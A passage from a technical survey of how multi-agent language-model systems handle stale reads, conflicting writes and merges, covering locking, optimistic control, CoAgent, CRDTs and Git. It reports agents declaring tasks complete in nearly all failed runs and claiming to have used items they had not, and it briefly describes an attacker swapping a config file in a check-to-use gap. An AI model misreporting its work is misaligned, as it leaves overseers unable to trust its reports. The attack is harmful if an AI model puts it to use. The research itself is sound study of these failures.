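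At one change per action, checking sends less data than announcing but takes longer, because the executor must wait for the owner's answer before acting. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend announcing changes up to a rate of one per action and checking above that. Batching announcements is a poor compromise. At four changes per action, announcing only after every 16 steps of work cut the delay to 61 milliseconds, but 291 of 330 actions followed stale plans.

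These delays will matter for few teams of language-model agents. A model call took about 0.6 seconds in the same study, and a coding agent's whole turn can take minutes, so even the slowest method adds little time. The choice of method matters more for agents that act many times a minute over slow connections.

### When the check misses a change or blocks everything

PlanFence cannot detect a change in an input that the developer forgot to declare. An automatic log catches only some of these inputs. In one of Khan's tests, the server could observe only 26.1% of the items agents referred to in a single step, because the rest came from their conversation history. Keeping the log for the whole session catches many more, but Khan puts the true coverage below 70%, since agents also claimed to have used items they had not.

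The opposite problem occurs when an action's inputs keep changing, because PlanFence blocks the action every time. Chen and colleagues simulated an agent that takes two seconds to make a new plan while another agent keeps changing the requirement. At two changes per second, PlanFence blocked all 30 actions. When the same number of changes affected only unrelated data, it blocked none.

The formula for random changes predicts these results well. A new plan stays valid for two seconds with probability e^(−2*λ*), where *λ* is the number of changes per second. For rates of 0.25, 1 and 2, this gives about 18, 4 and 1 completed actions out of 30, and the experiment produced 16, 4 and 0. Only the ratio of planning time to the time between changes matters, so the same arithmetic applies to slow agents. If planning takes five minutes and the file changes every ten, an agent that can retry needs 1.6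 attempts on average. If the file changes every minute, it needs about 148 attempts, which take more than twelve hours. The team then has to stop others from changing the file temporarily, for example with a lock.

### The gap between check and use

An input can also change after it passes the check. In the same simulations, PlanFence allowed 252 actions, and in one case the requirement changed about 9 milliseconds after the owner's answer arrived, just before the action took effect.

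Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. An attacker can exploit it, for example, by swapping in a malicious configuration file after an agent has inspected the original. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the first study devoted to such gaps in language-model agents was Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025). Later work found the same weakness in ten open-source agents that operate web browsers.

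Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. In 56 of them, a later tool call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could change in between. They tested three defences with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions, and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
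- Fusing two tools into a single call cut the average time between check and use from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of runs that contained a gap fell from 12% to 8%. These percentages may include only the gaps that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 vulnerable plans is about eight, and eight is 12% of 66 tasks. If so, the true share could be much higher.

Fusing the tools is the most convincing of the three defences. If a file changes at random about once every ten minutes, fusing lowers the chance of a change within the gap from about 0.3% to 0.01%. But the model can no longer act between the two calls, so fusing suits only pairs that need no judgement in between. An attacker also doesn't act at random and may be able to try many times. To close the gap completely, the service that carries out the action has to make the comparison in the same step, for example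 by refusing to ship unless the requirement is still at version 4. It must also check permissions in that step, because somebody may withdraw one after an earlier check.

### Memories from earlier sessions

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, so days or weeks may pass between checking a fact and using it. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that looks up a friend's payment account by phone number and remembers the result. The number later passes to someone else. The next time the user asks for a payment to that number, the assistant skips the lookup and pays the wrong person.

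In one test of 700 tasks in simulated apps, the data changed between sessions without notice. An agent that reused its notes completed 83.4% of the tasks correctly before the change and 18.4% after it. It also acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong recipient, 143 times, compared with once for an agent without memory.

Their remedy stores each answer with the facts it depends on and a few read-only queries that test those facts. The agent runs the queries before reusing the answer and solves the task again if any fails. With this check, accuracy after the change was 70.6%, compared with 68.9% for the agent without memory, so the main benefit was a 25.7% lower cost per successful task. Some checks can still miss changes. To confirm which song has the most plays, the agent checks only the top few songs, because checking them all would take too long. It would miss a song that jumped to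 first place from far down the list.

An agent's memory of how to use a tool can go stale too. In an example from Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, a calendar service renames the field "attendees" to "guests". An agent that has used the old version still writes "attendees", although the new definition is in its context. The service accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting without participants. The researchers compared agents with and without earlier experience, using six models:

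| Agent's earlier experience | Success with incomplete documentation | Success with complete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88–100% |
| With the current version | 100% | 100% |
| With a different version | 23% | 26–49% |

Experienced agents searched the documentation before their first write in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was valid. When the documentation was complete, agents reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs. Announcing the update barely helped. Reading the stored result after writing helped, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

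Xu and colleagues designed their test services to accept outdated requests without an error. Rejecting unknown fields would turn many of these silent failures into visible errors with almost no extra work. However, they cite a test in which four of five real services ignored an unknown field.

Some memories become invalid because of something a user mentions in passing. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 such scenarios. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the questions correctly. Its success depended on how the question was phrased, and on whether the new message concerned the remembered fact itself or affected it indirectly, as the broken leg does:

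| Type of question | Example | Same fact changed | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the old fact | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes the old fact | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the new fact | Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% | 55% |

Systems often answered wrongly even after finding the new message. One memory system, LightMem, retrieved it for 77.5% of the questions that asked about the old fact directly, but more than half of the answers in those cases were still wrong. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that decides which older memories are invalid as soon as a new message arrives, which raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. The study dates from May 2026, and newer models may notice more on their own.

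*STALE* tested only conversations with users, but the weakness on questions that assume an old fact could matter in teams of agents, where an orchestrator's instructions often contain such assumptions. If the planner in the shop example writes "since the price file uses `apply_code`, call it from the checkout page", a worker may act on a stale fact that it never read itself. Updating the worker's copy of the price file would not correct the instruction.

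## How can several agents change the same state without corrupting it?

Two agents with perfectly current information can still ruin each other's work if they act at the same time. Database engineers named the main ways this happens decades ago:

- In a lost update, two agents read the same version of a file, each edits its own copy, and the second save erases the first agent's edit.
- In a stale read, an agent acts on something that has changed since it read it, like the worker in the shop example that calls a renamed function.
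- In write skew, one agent finds no code that uses a setting and deletes the setting, while another sees the setting and writes code that uses it. They edit different files, but together they break the program.

The write skew example comes from *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027), which came out in October 2026, before its journal volume.

Serializability is the usual standard for preventing all three. A run is serializable if the agents could have produced the same outcome by working one after another in some order. Lyu and colleagues also require that each agent saw what it would have seen at its place in that order. Serializability rules out interference between agents, but not mistakes an agent would make when working alone, such as writing a bug.

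### A repair that misses one copy

Lyu and colleagues recorded a run that breaks this standard. It took place on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of servers. Each service has a deployment, which specifies the image (the packaged program) to run. A faulty update had put a bad image on three services (geo, profile and reservation). Agent A had to find and repair every affected deployment. Agent B had to copy geo's current image to prepare a canary, a trial copy of geo that would later receive a small share of real traffic.

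| Time | What happens | What the agent now believes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists all deployments | Three of them need repair |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image, which is still bad | This is the image to copy |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary with the bad image | The canary matches geo |
| 8.2 s | A puts the right image on the three services | The repair is complete |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had finished before A started, A would have found the canary in its list and repaired it along with the other three. Either order would have left the canary with the right image, so the actual result matches neither. No alarm went off, because a canary does nothing until somebody sends it traffic.

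Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would not have acted differently. This may be an overstatement, since A's final check listed the canary and A decided it was outside the task. A more careful agent might have looked at the canary's image.

A common precaution is to let each agent change only its own files. A and B already did this, because A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one. The problem came from what B had read. The rule that the canary should match geo also involved an object from each agent, so neither agent could enforce it alone.

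It is also hard to assign each agent separate files in advance. Mraz and colleagues describe a job to remove an outdated argument from Django, a web framework. The plan gives each agent its own part of the code, but two of them also need to edit the same test file. One agent's test setup replaces the other's, and the tests still pass because they run with the wrong setup.

### Locking first or checking afterwards

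Database theory has a simple test for serializability. Draw an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first has to come earlier in any matching serial order. This is the case if the second read or overwrote something the first had written, or if it changed something the first had already read. If the arrows form no loop, a matching order exists. (The test is slightly too strict, because some runs with a loop still end well.)

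In the canary case, B has to come before A because B read geo's image before A changed it. But A also has to come before B because A listed the deployments before B added one, so the arrows form a loop.

Two-phase locking prevents such loops by making agents wait. An agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads, so others can read it but not change it, and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, so others can do neither. It holds all its locks until it has finished.

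As with two-phase commit, slow agents hold their locks for minutes. They also read widely at the start, so they soon hold shared locks on data that other agents need to change. If two agents each wait for a lock the other holds, they deadlock, and the system has to cancel one and undo its work.

When Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case with locks, agents A and B deadlocked. B could not add a deployment to the list that A had locked, and A could not change the image that B had locked. After about 16 seconds, the system cancelled B, which had to start over and then wait for A to finish. The whole job took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents took turns.

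Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without locks. The system keeps each agent's writes in a private copy and records which data the agent reads. When the agent finishes, the system checks whether another agent has changed any of that data in the meantime. If not, it publishes all the writes in one step. Otherwise, it discards them and the agent starts again. Khan's S-Bus server, described in the previous section, applies this method to agents' shared text.

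A database program can restart quickly, but an agent may have to repeat minutes of model calls. An agent is also more likely to have to restart the more it reads. If each item has a 1% chance of changing during the run, an agent that reads 10 items has to restart about 10% of the time. An agent that reads 159 files, the average for Claude Opus in the bug-fixing tests mentioned in the first section, has to restart about 80% of the time and needs five attempts on average. Most of the changes that force a restart would make no difference to the agent's work.

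In the canary case, B began by scanning the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs counted as a conflict. B threw away about 32 seconds of work, and the job took 63.7 seconds.

Optimistic control is hard to use on live systems because it needs a private copy to hold unfinished changes, and a running cluster or payment service usually has none. An agent diagnosing a fault may also need to see what one change does before choosing the next step. Locking on a live system also requires a way to reverse changes after a deadlock, because those made by the cancelled agent have already taken effect.

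### Notifying the agent

Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent system notifies agents of conflicts instead of blocking or restarting them. It relies on a language model's ability to judge whether a change matters to its plan and redo only the steps that depended on it, which an ordinary database program cannot do.

Notifying every agent of every change can cause an endless loop of updates. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8. Agent A has to set *x* to half of *y*, and agent B has to set *y* to half of *x*. Both read 8 and write 4. Each then learns that its input has changed to 4, so it writes 2, then 1, and so on. If A had worked first and B second, the job would have ended after two writes, with *x* = 4 and *y* = 2.

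CoAgent breaks the loop by fixing the agents' order at launch and sending notices only from earlier agents to later ones. If A comes first, it sets *x* to 4 and receives no notice of B's changes. B may first set *y* to 4, but it then receives a notice about the new *x*, changes *y* to 2 and stops.

The full protocol works as follows:

1. The system gives each agent a place in the order, although all of them run at the same time.
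2. When an agent reads something, it sees changes by earlier agents but not by later ones. If a later agent has already changed the object, the system supplies a saved copy or a recorded result from before that change. If it has neither, it undoes the later change, performs the read, and lets the later agent decide whether to try again.
3. Writes take effect on the live system at once.
4. If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the system adds a notice with the new value to the later agent's context. The model decides whether the change matters and corrects only the affected steps.
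5. If an earlier agent writes to an object after a later agent has done so, the system undoes the later write, applies the earlier one and then repeats the later one. It can skip this when the later write replaces the whole value, because the earlier write would disappear anyway.
6. An action that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, waits until all earlier agents have finished.

The fifth rule requires each write to have an inverse, much like the compensations in a saga. The tool has to prepare the inverse before the write takes effect. For example, a tool saves a database's contents before deleting it, because they can't be reconstructed afterward.

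In the canary case, A came before B in the order. When A repaired geo's image, CoAgent sent B a notice with the new value. B reread the image, concluded that only one field of its canary depended on it, and corrected that field. The correction came 6.4 seconds after A's write, and no agent had to wait. A's list still lacked the canary, which is correct when B comes second. The whole job took 32.8 seconds, one second longer than with no coordination.

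### What the proof assumes

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that this protocol gives the same result as the chosen order, once every agent has finished and dealt with all its notices. It rests on three assumptions:

- Each agent would succeed if it worked alone, and the tasks make sense in any order.
- Every action goes through a tool that correctly declares what it reads and writes, and agents read their notices before they act again.
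- The model correctly judges which notices matter and corrects exactly the steps they affect.

Software can enforce most of the second assumption but not the third. With locking or optimistic control, a misjudgement by the model cannot break serializability, because the system handles conflicts without relying on the model. CoAgent gives up that guarantee for speed. In 5 of 100 trials with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, the agent misjudged a notice. If a longer job needed ten such judgements, each with an independent 5% chance of error, about 40% of jobs would contain at least one error.

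The second assumption is awkward because many agents work through a command line, where one command can touch almost anything. CoAgent therefore has a separate agent, ToolSmith, that builds tools with declared effects when other agents ask for them. ToolSmith may inspect the target system but not change it. On 71 server-maintenance tasks, it built 25 tools. Agents that used them solved 63 tasks, while agents with an unrestricted command line solved 45 and took more time and money. Some of this gain probably came from the tool list itself rather than from declared effects. The list grew from task to task and served as a checklist of earlier faults, which the command-line agents did not have.

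### Speed and cost under constant conflict

To compare the methods, Lyu and colleagues chose five office tasks and five server-repair tasks, and wrote a second task for each that would conflict with it. They ran each pair ten times per method:

| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Tokens compared with taking turns | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | about 1× | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
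| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | above 1× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | The model misjudged a notice in 5% of trials |

CoAgent kept most of the speedup from working in parallel, while the classical methods lost nearly all of it. But each trial involved only two agents, with tasks that Lyu and colleagues designed to conflict. Optimistic control looks worst when tasks conflict, because it adds work mainly when it has to start again.

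Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, measured how many extra tokens optimistic control uses when it rejects agents' work. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the percentage increase in tokens was roughly 1.08 times the percentage of attempts rejected. Rejecting 14% of attempts used about 15% more tokens, and rejecting 93% used about twice as many. On three ordinary workloads with larger models, the clearest increase was about 8%, on one of them. Locking raised the cost of one workload by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

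On the three ordinary workloads, optimistic control increased token use by far less than the 83% in CoAgent's tests, partly because conflicts were rarer on two of them. After a rejection, an agent also repeated at most one model answer, whereas in CoAgent's tests it repeated its whole task. Some of the increases were also small because the work wasn't finished. When an editor and a reviewer shared a document, both locking and optimistic control discarded the reviewer's change in every session.

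### A machine-checked list of faults

Khan's main contribution is a set of precise definitions of faults, with proofs that a computer has checked. The faults themselves are close relatives of old database problems. Four of them form a hierarchy, in which each level excludes one more fault than the level below:

| Level | Fault it adds to the excluded ones | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | |
| 1 | An agent writes an answer based on a value that changed while the model was working | An agent books a flight for 14 June after the user has moved the trip to 21 June |
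| 2 | An agent's finished work depends on a result that the system has withdrawn | A worker's result stands although the supervisor has retracted the plan behind it |
| 3 | An agent's actions take effect in the wrong order | A website opens before its database exists |
| 4 | A tool disappears after the agent has planned to use it | An agent calls a payment tool that an administrator has removed |

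Khan ordered the four faults for practical reasons, and a different order would work equally well mathematically. The proofs cover programs that detect the faults and at least one way of preventing each. Khan tested the first two prevention methods with live agents and the last two only in scripted tests.

Giving an agent a perfectly consistent snapshot of the state at the start does not prevent the level 1 fault, because the snapshot may be out of date by the time the agent writes. The system has to check the state again at the time of the write.

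Khan also tested how often such faults matter by giving the model the new value and observing whether its decision changed. The decision changed in all 43 cases for an agent reviewing a document, in 18 of 33 for an engineer agent resolving a support ticket, and in none of 100 for an agent writing its own text. These results support the idea behind CoAgent that many conflicts need no repair, and suggest that a system could save effort by treating roles differently.

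### Bugs in widely used frameworks

Khan reproduced several faults in released software. LangGraph's standard component for tool calls runs all the calls from one model turn at the same time. Khan asked models to create a database, update its structure, load data, build a search index and open the site to visitors. GPT-4o-mini requested several steps at once in all 30 runs, and in 22 runs the steps took effect in the wrong order. In some cases the test program sent visitors to a database that did not exist yet.

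The conversation record did not show the problem, because LangGraph lists results in the order of the requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 made one call per turn and never triggered the fault. Running the calls one after another eliminated it for the other models. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so the rate of 22 in 30 is weak evidence of how often the fault occurs in everyday use, but any team whose tools depend on order could encounter it.

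The other bugs were lost updates. In deer-flow, an open-source agent application from ByteDance, a to-do list disappeared at the end of a run because a later step overwrote it with an empty value. Developers fixed this with a rule for combining the values, but the fix conflicted with another component that defined the same list differently.

Letta, another framework, lets agents share a block of memory. Khan had four agents add their next steps to a shared plan at the same time, and over six rounds 18 of 24 additions disappeared. Letta's documentation warns of this and advises giving each agent its own section. Separate sections would have saved the additions but would not have helped in the canary case.

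LangGraph raises an error if two steps write to the same item at the same time and the developer has not specified how to combine the values. Khan found mentions of this error in 34 outside projects, so developers do run into such conflicts. The count doesn't measure how often they occur, and it excludes updates that were lost without an error.

### Recording what an agent has touched

All these methods depend on knowing what each agent has read and written, which Mraz and colleagues call the agent's state footprint. The footprint covers the agent's own context and local files, the orchestrator's plans and task records, and external systems such as databases and web services. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. Mraz and colleagues propose that the orchestrator record all footprints and put every conflicting pair of tasks in order, using ordinary code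 that does not depend on the model's judgement.

The same record would help with recovery. If a task fails, the orchestrator could undo the task's writes and the work that relied on them, and leave everything else running. It could also reuse any earlier result whose inputs have not changed.

Nobody knows an agent's footprint in advance, because the agent decides what to read as it works. Recording everything it sees is safe but produces many false conflicts, as in the example of the 159 files. Recording reads by function instead of by file would produce fewer false conflicts but take more work. Searches also count as reads, even when they find nothing. The agent that deleted an unused setting relied on there being no code that used it, just as agent A relied on the canary not being in the list.

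Mraz and colleagues have not built this orchestrator, but they tested its central idea on the Django job with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Running the tasks one at a time caused no errors. Running them in parallel according to the original plan took about 40% less time but broke the code. When given the failed plan, the planner identified the missing dependencies and wrote a new plan, which worked with both models and took about 19% less time than running the tasks one at a time. Respecting the dependencies therefore cut the time saved by about half. But the planner found these dependencies only after a failure, and a real orchestrator would have to find them while the agents were working.

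External services would have to change too. Mraz and colleagues want them to accept a task's identifier, keep writes provisional until the orchestrator confirms them, and refuse a write if the data it was based on has changed. Services should also declare which operations they can reverse and offer copies that take few resources to create, so agents can test changes on them. Few services do all of this today, and an orchestrator cannot fill the gaps on its own.

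Unlike Lyu and colleagues, they doubt that full serializability suits agents, whose tasks may last for hours and contain subtasks. They would set weaker rules for each kind of resource and accept a repaired result if it meets the job's requirements, for example that the code compiles and passes its tests. Their approach is more flexible, but it protects only written requirements. In the canary case, the repair agent had no instruction to check new deployments, and a test of the three repaired services would have passed.

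### Concurrency faults or poor reasoning?

In a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Yang and colleagues argue more broadly that many failures that researchers attribute to poor coordination or communication are really concurrency faults. For example, one agent announces a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. They limit the claim to agents that share changeable state and spend a long time reasoning between actions. In their conference slides, they also argue that better models will not solve the problem, because the chance of a conflict approaches certainty as the number of agents grows.

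The examples are convincing, but the statistics support the claim less well. They come from Silo-Bench, a test in which each agent holds only part of the information needed for a task. Yang and colleagues attribute 37.2% of failures, in which agents submitted an answer too early, to missing barriers (points where every agent has to wait for the others). They attribute another 29.9%, in which agents did not settle on the same answer, to conflicting states.

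*Silo-Bench* (2026) itself offers a different explanation: agents find suitable ways to communicate but fail to compute the correct result from what they exchange. An agent may answer too early because no barrier stopped it, or because it didn't understand that information was missing. The percentages fit both explanations. Yang and colleagues also say that the risk of concurrency faults is lower in systems with separate inputs, which the agents in Silo-Bench have.

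Yang and colleagues' other main figure comes from MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems, which attributes 36.9% of failures to "inter-agent misalignment". They trace this misalignment to stale reads and inconsistent state. But according to *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), the category covers agents that restart a conversation, drift away from the task or ignore what others tell them. None of these requires a change to shared state.

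*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 32.3% of failures to misalignment. Restarted conversations, task drift, ignored input and failure to ask for clarification account for 18.3 of those percentage points. Design problems, such as agents disobeying their instructions, account for another 44.2% of failures. *ToMAS* (2026) likewise traces most failures to poor specification and coordination, and describes agents that exchange messages successfully but do not combine what they have learned.

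Khan searched 600 recorded runs in the public MAST data for the level 1 fault and found none, which puts the true rate for such runs below about 0.6%. Khan's software could not read the formats of another 642 runs. Very few of the 600 runs had agents reading and changing the same state, so the fault could hardly occur. The result is a reason not to use MAST as evidence for concurrency faults, but it does not show that these faults are rare in teams that share files.

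Comparisons that change only how agents share their work are better evidence. Yang and colleagues cite one from CAID, a system for coding agents. Agents with separate copies of the code solved 63.3% of tasks. Agents in one shared workspace solved 55.5%, which was less than the 57.2% a single agent solved.

Running the same agents one at a time separates the two explanations even more clearly, because it removes interference but not poor reasoning. In CoAgent's tests, taking turns was the most accurate method, and 87% of trials went wrong when the same agents worked in parallel without coordination, so Yang and colleagues are right about those tasks.

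Two of the other coding tasks that Mraz and colleagues tested had the opposite result. The descriptions gave only a limited diagnosis of the problem, and every planner produced a faulty plan, whether the agents then worked in turn or in parallel. Even in the Django job, one agent relied on code that another had already deleted. Those two agents worked one after the other, so a lock would not have prevented the error, which arose because the plan omitted the dependency.

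## When can copies of the state diverge and be merged later?

Locks, version checks and CoAgent's notices all require agents to stay in contact with the shared state. Suppose two agents are testing the shop's discount feature on separate machines, each with its own copy of a bug list, and the connection between the machines breaks. The agents can wait until the connection is restored, or keep working on their separate copies and merge them later.

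The CAP theorem (for consistency, availability and partition tolerance) proves that no design can avoid this choice. A partition is a break that stops messages between parts of a network. If partitions can happen, no system can guarantee both of these properties:

- Consistency: the copies behave like a single copy, so every read returns the most recent write.
- Availability: every working machine that receives a request eventually gives a valid answer.

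In the proof, a write reaches one machine during a partition, and that machine has to accept it. A read then reaches the other machine, which has received no message about the write. It has to answer, so it returns the old value.

Both terms have narrower meanings here than in everyday use. Consistency concerns a single stored value, so it doesn't prevent two files from contradicting each other. Availability is a property of the algorithm, not a measure of how often the service works. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) points out that many systems with excellent uptime are "unavailable" in this sense. For example, an agent that cannot reach the leader of a Raft group cannot write anything, even if it can reach another server.

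Agents can often wait for an outage to end, since ten seconds adds little to a five-minute turn. But many teams deliberately let copies diverge by giving each agent its own copy of the code, and they have to merge these copies later even if the network never fails.

### Copies that always converge

Systems that keep running during a partition usually guarantee eventual consistency, which means that if changes stop, all copies eventually return the same value. This is a liveness property with no deadline, and it doesn't determine which changes survive. If two agents edit separate copies of a bug list, a system could satisfy it by keeping the copy with the later timestamp and deleting everything the other agent found.

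A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) avoids this loss for some kinds of data. Its copies can always merge automatically, and the order of the merges doesn't affect the result. The simplest example is a set that only grows:

1. Both copies of the bug list contain "rounding error".
2. The connection breaks. Agent A adds "expired codes accepted". Agent B adds "expired codes accepted" and "wrong total on phones".
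3. The connection returns, and each machine takes the union of the two sets. Both now hold the same three bugs.

Merging the same copy twice changes nothing, so the machines can resend their sets until they arrive. However, the union removes duplicates only if they are identical. If B had written "old codes still work", the list would contain the same bug twice.

To remove items, the agents need a second growing set that lists the removed ones. They see everything in the first set that is not in the second. The software can give each new report its own number so that a bug can be listed again after its removal.

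A CRDT cannot enforce a rule that depends on both copies at once. Suppose agents A and B share a budget with 100 dollars left and record purchases in a grow-only set. While the connection is down, A spends 100 dollars on server time and B spends 100 dollars on test phones. The sets later merge without conflict and both machines hold the same record, but the team has overspent by 100 dollars. Giving each agent 50 dollars beforehand would prevent this, but then neither could buy anything that costs 60 dollars.

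### The CALM theorem

*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains which problems agents can solve without this kind of coordination. A program *P* is monotonic if more input can only add to its output, that is, if *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*) whenever *S* ⊆ *T*. The CALM theorem (consistency as logical monotonicity) states that monotonic programs, and only those, can run on several machines without coordination and still be consistent, meaning that their final output doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive.

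Finding a deadlock is monotonic because once two machines have established that two agents are waiting for each other's locks, no further message about existing locks can make that untrue. Finding an unused setting is not monotonic, because another file may contain code that uses it. Even a machine that holds every file has to query the others to learn whether they have more, which counts as coordination under the theorem.

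Agents can append findings to a shared list without coordinating, but they usually need to coordinate when they revise a shared summary. A summary statement such as "The discount feature has no security flaws" becomes false as soon as another agent reports a flaw, and an agent that rewrites a paragraph may erase what another has just added.

Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a way to reduce the problem for online shopping carts. Customers can add and remove items without coordination, but checkout has to include every change made before it. The customer's browser therefore sends a list of those changes with the checkout request, and each server waits until it has processed them all. A summary could similarly list the findings it covers, so that "Findings 1 to 40 include no security flaw" remains true when finding 41 arrives.

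Whether a result grows also depends on what it means. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) gives the example of an election with three voters. If "no majority yet" means that the election is still open, it causes no trouble, because a later winner only adds information. If it is the final result, somebody must first close the polls, a commitment that rules out later votes. The theorem's original proof covered only programs in a database query language. The paper extends the theorem to tasks with several acceptable outcomes, such as choosing a leader.

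The theorem applies poorly to language models because a model can write different summaries from the same findings. The agents' copies of the list of findings will converge, but two agents that summarise the list separately will still produce two different texts.

### Writing code in one shared document

Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, had up to five agents write small web applications in a shared CRDT document. One agent wrote an outline with gaps marked "TODO". The others claimed gaps, filled them in and saw each other's edits as they worked. The experiment had 600 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, half of them parallel and half sequential, on six tasks:

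| Task | Sequential | Parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29% | +98% |
| Timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +36% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39% | +189% |

Parallel work was slower on the three tasks whose components shared the most data. Pugachev attributes these slowdowns to the extra code that parallel agents wrote, because the agents took less time per character on every task except the Markdown editor. But a user who wants a timer still waits longer for it, and a model that graded the applications scored the parallel runs only 1% higher overall, despite the extra code.

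The text merged successfully in every run, but some of the merged programs declared the same thing twice or used mismatched data types. From an inspection of 60 runs, Pugachev estimates that 5–10% of runs had such conflicts in meaning. The paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. Because no mix of those rates can average 5–10%, the inspection shows that these conflicts occur but not how often.

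An agent claims a gap by writing its name next to it, waiting 50 milliseconds and checking whether its name is still there. Pugachev's proof that only one agent can succeed assumes that all competing claims have arrived by then. But the median delay for an update was 50 milliseconds, and 5% of updates took 200 or more, so two agents could each see their own name and treat the gap as theirs.

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) adds explicit file claims to a shared CRDT workspace, and a server rejects a claim if another agent already holds the file. On one task, building a financial ledger, a model graded the results from 0 to 1. Pairs of agents with claims averaged 0.669, and pairs with only the shared workspace averaged 0.575. Pairs with separate copies averaged 0.456, less than the 0.544 of a single agent. The separate copies did badly partly because the merging rule was crude and replaced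 the earlier version of a file with the later one if both agents had written it. The advantage of claims over the shared workspace alone is less certain because those averages come from only 14 and 11 runs.

### When Git reports no conflict

Git merges two versions by comparing each with their last common ancestor. If only one side has changed a passage, Git accepts the change. If both have changed it differently, Git reports a conflict and leaves the decision to a person or another program.

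*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) calls these textual conflicts and distinguishes them from two kinds that Git cannot detect: build conflicts, where the merged code doesn't compile, and semantic conflicts, where it compiles but behaves wrongly.

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example that could occur in the discount-code shop. One agent caches recent prices to speed up lookups, and changes the existing update function to clear outdated entries. Another agent, working from the old code, adds a function that updates many prices directly in the database. Both changes pass their tests, and Git merges them without a conflict. When the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, customers still see 100 because the function doesn't clear the cached price.

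Xia and colleagues found failures of this general kind in 105 of 108 runs on tasks designed so that one change broke a function the other relied on. They found one such failure in 834 runs on pairs of changes that developers had reviewed and accepted. Neither result measures how often unreviewed agents interfere, because the first set of tasks guaranteed a clash and reviewers had probably removed most clashes from the second. Giving one agent a short description of the other's finished change prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs.

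Git can also lose work without reporting a conflict. In a case from *CooperBench* (2026), one agent added two functions to a file while another rewrote a class in the same area. Git reported no conflicts, but the two functions were missing from the merged file.

### A swarm that writes a wiki

Merging prose is harder, Escriva writes in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*. The article describes Foundation, a product of the database company Chroma in which many agents turn company data into a shared wiki. Chroma wanted to maximise goodput, the share of paid reasoning that is kept rather than thrown away and repeated. The article is a company's account of its own product and gives no goodput figures for any of the methods it compares.

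Escriva reports that Chroma lost more finished work with Git than with anything else it tried. Git compares lines, which suits code because most edits to code are local. Agents that maintain a wiki also summarise and reorganise whole pages, so their edits collide more often. After a conflict, an agent had to read the page again and redo its edit, and it often gave up instead. One wrote: "Rather than fight the merge, let me just skip the root page update." Of eight abandoned updates in the article, three followed repeated conflicts, four followed a warning that the page had changed, and only the eighth was unnecessary.

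Escriva also rejects optimistic concurrency control, because its restarts waste too much reasoning. Shared locks led to more interruptions than exclusive ones. Chroma's method, Fission, therefore locks a page for one agent as soon as that agent reads it. If an older job needs the page, the younger job loses its locks and starts again, but its finished edits stay in the wiki.

Fission avoids merging, but it leaves half-finished updates visible to others. The restarted agent also has to recognise its own earlier edits, or it may add the same facts twice. These risks are acceptable in a wiki, where one correct edit is useful without the next, but not in a bank transfer, where money could leave one account without reaching the other.

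### Can a language model merge two authors' work?

A model can read both versions and try to infer what each author wanted. *Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) tested this on 7,938 conflicts from public code repositories. The best models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the developers' own solution in less than 60% of cases. These models are now old, and the comparison ignores only differences in comments and formatting, so it rejects some correct solutions. A match also doesn't prove that both authors got what they wanted. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers resolved many conflicts by keeping one side and discarding the other.

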